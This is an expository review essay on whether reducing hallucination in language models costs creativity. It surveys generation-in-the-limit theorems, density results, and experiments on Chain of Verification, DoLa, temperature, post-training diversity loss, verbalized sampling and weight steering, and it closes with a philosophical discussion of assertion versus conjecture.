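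In the toy case, suppose the opponent reveals 2, 3, 4 and so on but holds back 1. If 1 is forbidden, a valid generator must eventually drop it from the numbers it can output. As soon as it does, the opponent reveals 1 and starts holding back the smallest number that has not yet appeared. If this goes on for ever, every number eventually appears, so the language is all the whole numbers, and the generator fails because it has dropped a valid number again and again. If it stops, there is some number the generator never drops, and the opponent can make the generator fail by making that number the forbidden one.

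Negative examples remove the obstacle. Suppose the opponent must also eventually reveal every number that is not in the language. The generator can then treat each number as allowed until the opponent rules it out. If no number is forbidden, the generator is right from the start, and if 7 is forbidden, it is right once 7 is revealed. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with both kinds of example, valid generation with full breadth is possible for every countable list of languages. They see this as theoretical support for post-training, where low scores can serve as negative examples. Real feedback is finite and sometimes wrong, while the theorem requires a correct label for every string eventually. Still, the theorem shows that the conflict comes from learning only from good examples, which is roughly what pretraining does.

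### How much variety survives

Kalai and colleagues sum up this line of work by saying a model that generalises beyond its training data will either hallucinate or suffer mode collapse. This is less severe than it sounds, because mode collapse usually means producing only a narrow range of valid outputs, but in the theorem a model that misses even one valid output counts as collapsed.

In the toy case, a generator can be valid by holding back just one number at a time. At each step, it names the second-smallest number that neither side has named. If the opponent reveals 1, 2, 4 and 6, the generator names 3, 5, 7 and 9. It can name the forbidden number at most once, because it never repeats itself. If it hasn't named it, that number eventually becomes the smallest one left, and the generator skips it from then on. By the strict definition, this generator shows mode collapse if the language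 is all the whole numbers, since there is always one valid number that it won't name.

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, introduced a measure that captures such differences. They list the language's members in a fixed order and calculate what share of the first n the generator ever produces. The lower density is the lowest value that this share keeps approaching as n grows. The generator that holds back one number has a lower density of one half. The cautious one, which always names a number larger than any it has seen, can do far worse. If the opponent jumps to 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and reveals one small number after each jump, the cautious generator names only ten numbers below a million, and its lower density is zero.

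Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm has the same weakness. It keeps a chain of candidate languages, each inside the one before, and moves down the chain to make sure it ends up inside the true language. Since it cannot detect when it has gone far enough, it keeps descending. Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm can also move back up the chain without going too far too often, and they proved that it always reaches a lower density of at least 1/8.

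Seven months later, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised the figure to one half, the best possible. The generator can't guarantee more because the two sides take turns, and an opponent who always reveals the first unused member of the language gets to half of them first. This would happen even if the generator knew the language perfectly, so the limit doesn't come from requiring it to be truthful.

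They also considered an opponent who reveals only part of the language, which is closer to the position of a model with incomplete training data. If the revealed part has density α, the generator can still reach density α/2, or 30 percent when 60 percent is revealed, and no generator can guarantee more. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) gets the same guarantee by expanding the list of candidates to include their overlaps, then running a different algorithm on it.

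The results about full breadth and the results about density are consistent. A generator may never be able to offer every valid output at once, but it can stop making errors and go on to produce as large a share of the language as the game allows. In this setting, eliminating errors rules out completeness but still allows a great deal of variety.

### Deadlines and permitted errors

A generator in this game has unlimited time. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) added deadlines in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*. They rank outputs by some preference, such as simplicity or plausibility, and give each one a deadline. Late outputs don't count. They proved that for some lists of candidates, any generator that eventually stops making errors has a lower density of zero, however generous the deadlines.

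To see why, suppose the language is either all the whole numbers, or the powers of two together with every number up to some unknown limit. The opponent reveals 1 to 10 and then only powers of two for a very long time. The limit could be 10, so a generator that must stop making errors has to output only powers of two. Meanwhile, the deadlines for 11, 12, 13 and many other numbers pass. Then the opponent reveals the numbers up to 1,000 and goes back to powers of two for even longer. If the language turns out to be all the whole numbers, the generator has missed nearly all the deadlines in these stretches.

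Ganju and colleagues solve the problem by letting the generator gamble occasionally. It can go on making errors forever, as long as they become a smaller and smaller share of its output. It can then reach a density of one half again, provided that the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to rank. For example, suppose each number's deadline is the square of its rank, so the thousandth number is due by step one million. To produce half of the first thousand numbers on time, the generator needs about 500 gambles in a million outputs. If the limit really was 10, nearly all of those gambles are errors.

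This is the strongest theorem in favour of a trade-off, and it supports what Altman said about models that speak only when they are completely sure. A generator that takes no risks will miss things it could have produced in time. But the errors count as hallucinations only because the game has no way to mark a guess. If the generator could offer 11 as an untested possibility, it would meet the same deadlines without claiming anything false. The theorem also concerns the worst case, where an opponent picks the most misleading order of examples, and nobody assembles training data that way.

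Allowing more errors doesn't always bring more variety. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) removed the deadlines and asked what a generator gains if it may be wrong in a fixed share β of its steps indefinitely. They found a strict hierarchy in which, for every β above zero, a generator can generate from some collection of languages with that error rate but not with any lower one. For some collections, an algorithm may never produce a correct output, however many errors it is allowed.

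They then added breadth to the analysis. For every such β and every density α up to one half, they built a collection in which a generator can reach density α with error rate β. No generator can make fewer errors there, even with no breadth, and none can reach a higher density, however many errors it makes. Hallucination is therefore necessary in these collections, but hallucinating more does not increase density. Panigrahi and colleagues leave open whether it would in any other collection in their model.

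The hierarchy exists only for uncountable collections, which have too many members to number. For countable ones, the earlier result still holds, and a generator can reach one half with only finitely many errors. All languages whose rules can be written in a finite text belong to one countable collection, because finite texts can be numbered. The hierarchy therefore concerns the limits of the theory and has little bearing on any task that people could specify.

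### Papers that state the trade-off directly

Creativity does not appear in any of these theorems. Some papers do state a mathematical trade-off between creativity and factuality, but they assume the conflict instead of proving it.

A 2023 mathematical analysis of GPT models defines a model's creativity as the entropy of its next-token probabilities divided by the highest possible entropy. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. By this definition, a model that puts all its probability on the correct birthday has zero creativity, while one that has no information about the date and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 days has an entropy of about 8.5 bits. A model that chose every token uniformly at random would get the highest score. The analysis also treats hallucination as the production of unlikely tokens and links it to high entropy, so hallucination and creativity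 rise together by definition. It then assumes that hallucination can enhance creativity, and uses this assumption to derive that creativity is higher when hallucination is present.

The same analysis proposes training a model on a weighted sum of prediction error and creativity, and conjectures that some weight gives the best balance. Its calculation doesn't establish this, because for a fixed model the sum changes linearly with the weight and so has no peak at an intermediate weight.

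Mohsin and colleagues also assume their trade-off between accuracy and creativity, but their arguments that hallucination is inevitable have more substance. In one, they list all the models in some class and all possible questions, then define the truth so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second about the second, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. They also claim that each model is wrong about infinitely many questions. As written, their construction guarantees only one error per model, but repeating every model infinitely often in the list would fix this.

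This argument would apply to a dull model as much as to an inventive one, so it shows no conflict with creativity. It also counts abstention as hallucination, because if the model replies "I don't know" to its assigned question, the construction makes some other answer the true one. Another of their proofs uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can answer in every case. That proof allows only the answers yes and no. Under the falsehood definition, a model that says it can't tell has not hallucinated.

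*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) proves less than its title suggests. It treats a model as a set of components whose forecasts may compete, and proves that certain desirable properties then conflict. Each theorem depends on a condition, and in the models it examines, removing that condition removes the conflict. The paper finds excess confidence, which can accompany correct as well as false answers, and it states that its main theorem does not prove that a model's output must be incorrect.

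### Why breadth is not creativity

Even a theorem linking truth to a loss of breadth would not show that truth reduces creativity. In the toy case, a generator with perfect breadth can output any whole number missing from its training data. All its outputs are new and valid, but none is interesting. Conversely, a mathematician who proves ten important theorems in a lifetime has done creative work, even though those theorems cover zero percent of mathematics by the density measure.

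Breadth is closer to divergent creativity, since both involve producing many different outputs. But people judge divergent creativity from a limited number of ideas, and a model that can't produce every valid story may still be able to produce more good ones than anyone could read. Experiments would have to show whether actual methods for reducing hallucination make ideas less varied.

In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to cover the value of outputs as well as their truth. They consider a system that generates mathematics with the help of a proof checker, and sort its outputs into false statements, valid but trivial ones, and valuable ones. As an example of the trivial kind, they had a short script generate and verify an equation that involves the golden ratio, the Gamma function and the Riemann zeta function but simplifies to 1 + 1 = 2.

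With a perfect checker, the system can avoid asserting anything false and still cover every valuable statement it has not yet seen, by producing everything the checker accepts. But the checker doesn't show which of the accepted statements are valuable. Li and colleagues prove that full breadth over exactly the valuable statements is possible for the same collections with or without a checker.

They also calculate how much triviality a system has to accept. Suppose the existing literature records a share α of all valuable mathematics. In the family of cases they analyse, a system that produces only finitely many trivial statements can cover at most α/2 of the valuable mathematics. A system that produces infinitely many can reach 1 − α/2, even if trivial statements make up a share of its output that shrinks toward zero, such as 1,000 in the first million. If α is 40 percent, these figures are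 20 and 80 percent.

As in the results on deadlines, a system that takes no risks covers less. But once a checker is available, a failed attempt produces a dull truth instead of a falsehood, so the system can explore widely without hallucinating. It still needs examples of mathematics that people value to learn which truths are worth having.

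## Do methods that reduce hallucination reduce creativity in tests?

Researchers can test the supposed trade-off directly by measuring a model's creativity with and without a method that makes it more factual, but few have done so. In the most direct study, one of three methods raised divergent creativity, one lowered it and one made little difference. Most of the other experiments that people cite change a model's temperature or post-training, both of which affect far more than how often the model is wrong.

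### Three methods and two benchmarks

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee and colleagues tested three methods that other researchers had developed to reduce hallucination. They used LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

Chain of Verification makes a model check its own draft. The model writes a first answer, then a list of questions that might expose errors in it. It answers them, turns the results into recommendations and rewrites the draft. For example, a model listing novelists born in Dublin might include a name, write and answer a question about where that writer was born, and remove the name if the answer is Cork.

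DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, changes how a language model picks each token. The model passes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can read a prediction from any of them. At each step, DoLa finds the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, and subtracts that layer's scores from the final scores. This favours tokens whose probability rose between the two layers. The scores are logarithms, so subtracting them divides the probabilities. For example, if the final layer gives the right city and a wrong city 40 percent each, and the earlier layer gave them 2 and 20 percent, the right city gets 40/2 = 20 and the wrong one gets 40/20 = 2. The right city is then ten times as likely as the wrong one.

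For retrieval, the program searched a large collection of coding tutorials, software documentation and past solutions, and added the three closest passages to the prompt. Banerjee and colleagues used retrieval only for programming, because a made-up story has no obvious reference library.

The programming benchmark, NeoCoder, has 199 problems from the contest site Codeforces, each with about 30 human solutions. The model solves each problem several times under a growing list of banned techniques, up to five. Its convergent score is the share of programs that pass every test and avoid every banned technique. Its divergent score is the average, over all its programs, of

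|T \ H| / |T|

where T is the set of techniques in the program, H is the set of techniques in the human solutions to that problem, and |T \ H| is the number of techniques in T but not in H. A program with five techniques, one of which no human solution uses, scores 20 percent.

The other benchmark, CS4, tests how models revise stories. GPT-4 writes a basic story from one of 50 instructions, and the model under test revises it to satisfy between 7 and 39 constraints. The convergent score multiplies the story's coherence, rated from 0 to 1, by the share of constraints it meets. The divergent score is higher when the story repeats itself less. It multiplies the shares of two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that are distinct, so a story with shares of 90, 95 and 98 percent scores about 0.84. Another model, GPT-5-mini, identified the programming techniques and judged the stories' coherence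 and whether they met the constraints.

### How the three methods changed creativity

Banerjee and colleagues report every change relative to the same model without the method, so a rise of 12.5 percent would take a score of 20 percent to 22.5. The approximate changes in divergent creativity were:

| Method | NeoCoder (programs) | CS4 (stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | up to +12.5% for LLaMA 1B; +2 to +4% for LLaMA 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B; −3 to +2% for Mistral 7B | +5 to +8% for LLaMA 1B and 8B; +2% for Mistral 7B |
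| DoLa | −2.5 to −1% for LLaMA 1B; mostly negative for Mistral 7B, with one rise to +3%; −1 to −0.5% for the others | down to −8% for LLaMA 1B; −3 to −2% for LLaMA 8B and Mistral 7B |
| Retrieval | between −5 and +3%, with no consistent direction | not tested |

Convergent creativity barely changed under any of the methods. The rise under Chain of Verification surprised the researchers, who suggest that questioning a draft stops the model from settling on its first idea, much as questions help people who are stuck. This is plausible, but the rise could also come from the second attempt that the method gives the model. Nobody has yet compared the method with simply asking the model to revise its draft, which would show whether the checking itself matters.

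The retrieval result is probably weak evidence about retrieval in general. Codeforces problems are framed as short stories, while the reference collection is technical, so the search may often have returned irrelevant passages. The researchers did not measure how relevant the passages were.

To examine DoLa more closely, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it was about to produce a divergently creative program. Probes on the early layers predicted this best. DoLa subtracts the predictions of earlier layers, so it may remove some of the variety they carry. The researchers then amplified the five layers most closely linked to creativity and suppressed the five least closely linked. Divergent creativity rose and convergent creativity did not fall. The probes had to be trained separately for each model, since probes trained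 on LLaMA did not work on Qwen.

This could be some evidence for the trade-off, because the layers that DoLa subtracts to improve factuality seem to be the ones that support variety. But Banerjee and colleagues did not check whether amplifying those layers made the models hallucinate more.

A study of image models appears to offer stronger support. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason in words about a picture before answering. They sorted the reasoning steps into normal and "divergent" ones, which follow associations, and found hallucinations about five times as often in the divergent steps. They then made the model favour words with firmer support in the picture whenever it seemed to be drifting. In one small model, GRIT-3B, a standard measure of invented objects in picture descriptions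 fell from 23.8 to 16.0, and accuracy on one set of questions about which objects were present rose from 78.1 to 81.0 percent.

Ma and colleagues did not measure creativity, and describing a picture accurately requires little of it. Their result shows that free association is a common source of error when the input contains the answer, but a novelist using the same model would have no reason to turn the correction on.

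### Was there any hallucination to remove?

Banerjee and colleagues did not measure hallucination, which is the biggest gap in their study. They relied on earlier evidence that the three methods make models more factual, and tested creativity on different tasks. Their closest measure of error is the convergent score on NeoCoder, because a program that calls a non-existent function will usually fail its tests. That score hardly changed, so the methods may have removed few errors from these programs. The stories contain few claims about the real world that could be false.

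The study is therefore evidence about the side effects of three methods on tasks where there was perhaps little hallucination. It still counts against the claim that any method for making a model more factual must make it less varied, but it doesn't show what happens to a model's ideas when its false statements become rarer.

The divergent scores have problems too. The NeoCoder formula has no term for correctness, so a broken program with an odd technique scores as well as a working one. It therefore measures only novelty, which is half of the standard definition of creativity. The largest gain came from the smallest model, LLaMA 1B, which one would expect to write the most broken programs. On CS4, a string of random words would get an almost perfect score for diversity, and a stock plot in fresh wording would also score well. Because each story is scored separately, a model that wrote the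 same story for every reader would not get a lower score for repeating itself.

The models were also small by current standards, and only the NeoCoder tests included the 70-billion-parameter model. Finally, none of the three methods trains a model to abstain. These tests therefore don't cover the case Altman warned about, in which a model answers only when it is sure. They also don't compare teaching a model more answers with teaching it to say "I don't know".

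### Temperature raises errors and variety together

He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, measured errors and variety on the same questions and concluded that creativity always comes with hallucination. They took 600 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 256 from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Each question had at least three accepted answers. Four LLaMA models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, answered each question 50 times.

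The researchers counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, which is broader than the falsehood definition because it includes answers the model might have marked as guesses. They measured creativity as the number of different correct answers among the 50, after grouping those with similar meanings. When they raised the temperature of LLaMA 3-8B from 0.6 to 1.0, both measures rose.

Lowering the temperature can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose a question has three correct answers, to which a model gives probabilities of 70, 8 and 2 percent, with the remaining 20 percent spread evenly over ten wrong answers. At a temperature of 1.0, the model is wrong 20 percent of the time, and 50 attempts contain about 2.6 different correct answers on average. At 0.6, it is wrong 2.5 percent of the time, but 50 attempts contain only about 1.8 different correct answers. The model is the same in both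 cases, but the lower temperature makes every unlikely answer rarer, including two of the correct ones.

Removing only the wrong answers while keeping the temperature at 1.0 cuts the error rate to zero and slightly raises the average number of different correct answers, to about 2.7. So the correlation that He and colleagues found shows that lowering the temperature reduces variety along with errors, but not that the two must fall together when a model or a verifier can tell right answers from wrong ones.

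He and colleagues also found that larger models tended to score higher on both creativity and hallucination. However, they tested only four models from different generations of LLaMA, and the largest is from an older generation than the smallest. This makes it hard to separate the effect of size from differences in training.

They also made each model stop early and answer from an intermediate layer, then scored each layer with equal weight on variety and the share of correct answers. The final layer was often not the best. In LLaMA 2-7B, layer 8 of 32 scored highest on both sets of questions. This fits the finding by Banerjee and colleagues that early layers are linked to divergent creativity, although the best layer depends partly on how much weight one gives to variety relative to accuracy.

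It is doubtful that clusters of trivia answers measure creativity. Every accepted answer is already on record, so none is new, and the score measures how much of a known list the model recalls. Accepted answers are often different names for one thing, such as "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy", which a grouping program may count as two ideas. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their definition of creativity is narrow and leaves out originality.

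In 2024, Peeperkorn and colleagues found that raising a language model's temperature made its outputs only slightly more novel, according to He and colleagues. This casts doubt on the common practice of treating temperature as a creativity setting. On the benchmark in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, "intelligent" and "defective" hallucinations had no simple positive correlation.

### How similar are the models' answers?

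Many people find chatbots bland. Efforts to make them truthful are only one possible cause, because developers change several things at once in post-training. They train models on example answers, then on comparisons in which people or other models pick the better of two answers, and often on tasks with automatic checks. Any of these steps could reduce variety, even if it has little to do with truth.

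The best-known evidence of blandness comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They used software to represent each answer's meaning as a list of numbers, then compared the lists to score how similar the answers were. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For 79 percent of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8.

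Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Using several models may therefore add less variety than one would hope. Raising the temperature to 2.0, with a sampling rule called min-p that discards very unlikely tokens, still left 61 percent of pairs of responses with a similarity above 0.8.

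Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers overstate the problem. Answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will look similar even when the ideas differ. The researchers paired answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs also scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains by this measure.

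Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's main example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time that seemed to fall into two clusters, rivers and weavers. Of the answers from 15 newer models, 80.5 percent used a river and 13.6 percent a weaver, and many rarer images also appeared. The models were repetitive, but time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics the researchers tried.

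Nobody knows how people would compare. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers, but discarded the answers because they suspected that most came from language models. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes its own comparison, with unrelated answers, only as a reference for the scale.

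### Why post-training makes answers alike

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the repetition to the people who compare answers. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues expressed this as a formula for the rating r that an answer y to a prompt x receives:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + noise

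The first term is how useful the answer really is, π_ref is the probability the model assigned to it before post-training, and α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. To estimate α, the researchers used 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. They got 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so the raters tended to find the more typical answer in a pair more helpful.

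Preference training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. Among answers of equal true value, the trained model then gives each one a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power

γ = 1 + α/β

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, then γ is 3. Three equally funny jokes with original probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent would then have probabilities of about 89, 11 and 0.4 percent, which makes the model's output less varied but no more truthful.

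Training a model on example answers can reduce variety more than preference training does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" version, which reasons before it answers, lost 62 percent of the base model's variety when developers trained it on example answers from two other models. Preference training removed only another 4 percent. The "Instruct" version learned from a wider range of examples and lost 38 percent at the first stage, but preference training removed another 23 percent. Think ended with 34 percent of the base model's variety and Instruct with 38 percent.

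Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model was right 56 percent of the time and the finished Think model 93 percent. A problem can have many different wrong answers, so removing them makes the answers more alike. To exclude this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among the correct answers only. For maths, 57 to 64 percent of the loss remained, and for instructions with strict formatting rules, 83 percent did. On two programming tests, 38 percent and less than 10 percent remained, so nearly all the variety lost on the second was in wrong answers.

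The variety of the stories fell by about 63 percent, even though creative writing has no wrong answers to remove. An AI judge still preferred these stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. Readers would probably be happier with any one story, but they would notice the formula after reading a hundred.

The clearest case of lost variety without a gain in truth comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The Think version's answers there were 79 percent less varied than the base model's. Choosing the most frequent of 16 answers gave lower accuracy than a single attempt because the models had converged on the misconceptions.

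In the Olmo 3 family, though, the models with the most varied output also made the most mistakes. A third version of Olmo 3 was trained directly on tasks with automatic checks, without the example answers or the preference training. It kept 93 percent of the original variety but got only 50 to 61 percent of the maths problems right, depending on the variant. This compares only a few training recipes, and some of the mistakes may reflect how much the models had learned. With 16 attempts at each problem, these variants produced at least one correct answer 94 to 97 percent of the time.

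A different training method can improve both variety and accuracy. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the loss of variety to the training penalty for drifting from the base model, which in its usual form gives too much weight to majority opinions. Its alternative splits the penalty into two parts, so that developers can control variety separately. Models trained this way gave more varied answers. They were also more accurate on difficult problems when they had many attempts, because varied attempts are less likely to all repeat the same wrong approach.

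### Getting variety back with a prompt

Zhang and colleagues found that changing the prompt can bring back variety that is missing after post-training, so post-training had not erased it. Their method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. A model that keeps giving the same joke when asked for one can still give a varied list, because a typical list of five jokes does not repeat the same joke.

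In *Verbalized Sampling*'s tests, the method raised a diversity score from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes. The researchers report that it recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety without reducing factual accuracy. If so, the method increases variety without the extra errors that a higher temperature causes.

The probabilities may matter less than the method's name suggests. Asking for five jokes without probabilities had already raised the score to 58.8. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a plain request for all the answers did about as well as a version with probabilities. After 100 answers from a small Llama model, the plain request had covered 92 percent of the possible answers and the version with probabilities 94 percent. With GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93 percent and the version with probabilities 87 percent.

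Schaeffer and colleagues got more variety by changing the wording of a request for one metaphor. When they told the model it was a poet known for startling images, or asked it to avoid what most models would write, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the answers they could classify to about 35 percent. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and they did not test the quality of the metaphors. This shows that models can move away from their most common idea on request, but not that they become more creative.

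Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone. They tested this by switching off the Think model's reasoning, which made its answers less accurate and no more varied. The prompting results suggest that other changes can recover much of the lost variety, though nobody has shown that they recover all of it.

### Creativity and knowledge in the same weights

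*CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that creativity and factual knowledge are entangled inside a model. Its method, which requires no further training, identifies the weights (the numbers that connect one layer to the next) that matter most when a model responds to prompts such as "Surprise me". It excludes any that matter equally for prompts such as "Be precise", then multiplies the remaining weights from this group by a constant greater than one.

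The researchers tried this on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In one test, the models listed ten nouns as unrelated as possible and were scored on the average distance between the nouns' meanings. The altered models reached the 94th percentile of human scores on average, compared with the 88th for models given creative examples in the prompt. In a larger study, 720 people rated ideas for game show challenges and unusual uses for everyday objects. They found the altered models' ideas more original, but the uses less practical. Original uses already tended to be less practical before the change, so this looks like a trade-off between novelty and usefulness rather than between novelty and truth.

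Schapiro and colleagues then gave the models 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy fell by 3.13 percentage points on average. To try to avoid this loss, they left unchanged any weights that mattered for a sample of MMLU questions. This roughly halved the number of weights they changed, but accuracy fell by a further 0.71 points. They conclude that divergent thinking and factual reasoning are "non-separable in weight space".

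The second result is surprising, but it has other possible explanations. If the method amplifies unprotected weights in earlier layers, the protected weights will receive distorted input, and the model may give worse answers. The researchers also chose the settings that most improved scores on the word test, without trying to limit the drop in MMLU scores. They acknowledge that the entanglement may come from their way of ranking weights rather than from the models. Applying an equally large change to randomly chosen weights would show how much accuracy a model loses from any disturbance of this size.

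Even if the entanglement is real, the experiment tests the reverse of the claim about hallucination. It shows that one way of boosting creativity reduces knowledge somewhat, not that adding knowledge, or declining to answer when knowledge is missing, reduces creativity. MMLU is a multiple-choice test that scores only the option the model picks, so it can't measure abstention. The layer experiment by Banerjee and colleagues also raised divergent creativity without reducing the share of correct programs, although writing a working program and recalling facts are different abilities.

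Even if generating ideas and checking facts rely on the same weights, a system doesn't have to use one version of those weights for both. The method only multiplies some of a model's weights, so an engineer can keep the original copy as well. A program could then generate ideas with the altered weights and check the facts with the original ones. Schapiro and colleagues similarly suggest using separate prompts or separate models for creative exploration and for selecting ideas.

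## What separates a useful generalisation from a fabrication?

A system that generates ideas loosely and checks them strictly needs a standard for deciding what to keep. Truth is an imperfect standard because a fabrication can be correct by chance. If a model states a random birthday for each of 1,000 strangers, about three will be right. The model guessed those three the same way as the other 997, so nobody has more reason to rely on them.

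A good idea can turn out to be false. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. Observers looked there in 1846 and found Neptune. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so in 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet they called Vulcan. It doesn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. But the Vulcan hypothesis was worth testing, because it came from the same reasoning that had led to Neptune.

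We also cannot judge a new idea by whether it is true, because nobody knows that yet. We can ask four other questions straight away. Does the answer follow from a regularity, or is it an arbitrary fact? Does evidence or reasoning support it? Does the model present it as fact, conjecture or fiction? Can anyone check it? To see what each question adds, suppose users ask a model for five things: the sum of two numbers that nobody has added before, a stranger's birthday, the rest of a half-remembered paper title, a possible cause of a disease, and a short story.

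### Does a regularity settle the answer?

A model that has learned arithmetic can work out that the sum of 58,316,204 and 7,945,877 is 66,262,081 without having seen it. It can't work out a stranger's birthday this way, because the date is arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues' proof explains why base models make errors on such facts, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) traces hallucinations to the "long tail" of the training data, the many facts that rarely appear there.

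The paper title is a less straightforward case. Bown asked GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith L. Downing that begins "Development and the". GPT-4 answered "Development and the Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?" and added a sentence about the paper's contents. The subtitle was wrong, although another article on a related subject does have that title. The answer did follow several regularities. Academic titles often have a colon and a playful subtitle, and a paper on the Baldwin effect, which concerns how learning can influence evolution, is likely to mention evolution. But hundreds of subtitles would fit these patterns, as would having no subtitle, and the right answer depended on what Downing chose.

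Fabrications are convincing because they usually have the right form. The name of an invented software package resembles the names of real ones, and an invented birthday is a real day of the year. A useful generalisation therefore needs a pattern that determines the answer, or at least makes it much more likely than other answers that also fit the pattern.

In the disease example, a doctor might ask a model trained only on text from before 1980 what causes stomach ulcers, and the model might suggest a bacterium. Bacteria cause inflammation in many other parts of the body, which supports the idea, but few bacteria survive in strong acid. Neither regularity settles the matter, and even a very reliable one can fail in a new case, as Newton's law of gravity did with Vulcan. The short story has no correct answer for a regularity to determine, so this question doesn't help to judge it.

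### What supports the answer?

A regularity can determine an answer even if the model doesn't use it. For example, a model may guess a long sum, getting the first and last digits right and making up the middle. If it adds column by column or runs a calculator, its answer has support. Arbitrary facts can have excellent support too. No rule gives the stranger's birthday, but a model that reads the date from a birth certificate isn't fabricating. For the birthday and the paper title, support matters more than regularity, because a good source makes an arbitrary fact as safe to report as a sum.

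New ideas need a different kind of support. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that search for sources and write reports, distinguishes deductive novelty, where conclusions follow logically from known facts, from generative novelty, which involves new combinations or perspectives. The sum is an example of deductive novelty, so its derivation is all the support it needs. Nothing known in 1980 implied the bacterial theory of ulcers, which makes it an example of generative novelty, but there was reason to take it seriously because researchers had occasionally reported spiral bacteria in stomachs for decades.

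The survey warns that outputs that look original may contain invented connections between sources. Among other things, it suggests removing sources systematically to see which ones a claim needs. Suppose a model reports that a drug halves the risk of stroke and cites a clinical trial. If it makes the same claim without access to the trial, it may not have relied on the trial in the first place. The claim could still be true, but the user would need to find out where it came from.

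An idea can also gain support after the model has produced it. In *Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction*, Galitsky (2026) used abductive reasoning (looking for the explanation that best accounts for the known facts) to find and repair flaws in explanations. Galitsky reports that this produced more feasible and non-trivial engineering inventions, and concludes that developers should govern hallucinations through structured reasoning instead of eliminating them outright. But under the falsehood definition, an explanation is no longer a hallucination once its false parts are removed. The result therefore supports repairing bad drafts where possible instead of discarding them, but it does not support leaving the falsehoods in.

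This matters for the argument that creativity and hallucination share a mechanism. Even if a model reached the bacterial theory through a loose association between words, that would not make the theory any worse, as long as someone could find good reasons to believe it before relying on it.

### Fact, conjecture or fiction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007) defines an assertion as a speech act in which something "is claimed to hold". A speech act is something one does by speaking, such as promising, asking or asserting. Philosophers distinguish the content of a speech act from its force, the way the speaker puts the content forward. "The door is shut" and "Is the door shut?" have the same content but differ in force.

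The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* compares asserting that there is a black hole at the centre of the Milky Way with conjecturing it. Both are correct only if the black hole is there. But someone who asserts it presents it as knowledge, so a listener can fairly ask "How do you know?" That question would be out of place after a conjecture, although a conjecture, unlike a mere guess, does need some reason behind it.

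Supposition commits a speaker to even less. Someone proving that there is no largest prime number may begin by supposing that there is one, and then derive a contradiction. They know the supposition is false, but they have not misled anyone, and a model that writes out the same proof has not hallucinated.

If asserting something requires knowledge, a lucky guess is a bad assertion even though it is true. A model that flatly stated in 1980 that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers would have been right, but it would have claimed more than its evidence allowed. This wouldn't count as a hallucination under the falsehood definition, so counting false statements can miss part of the problem.

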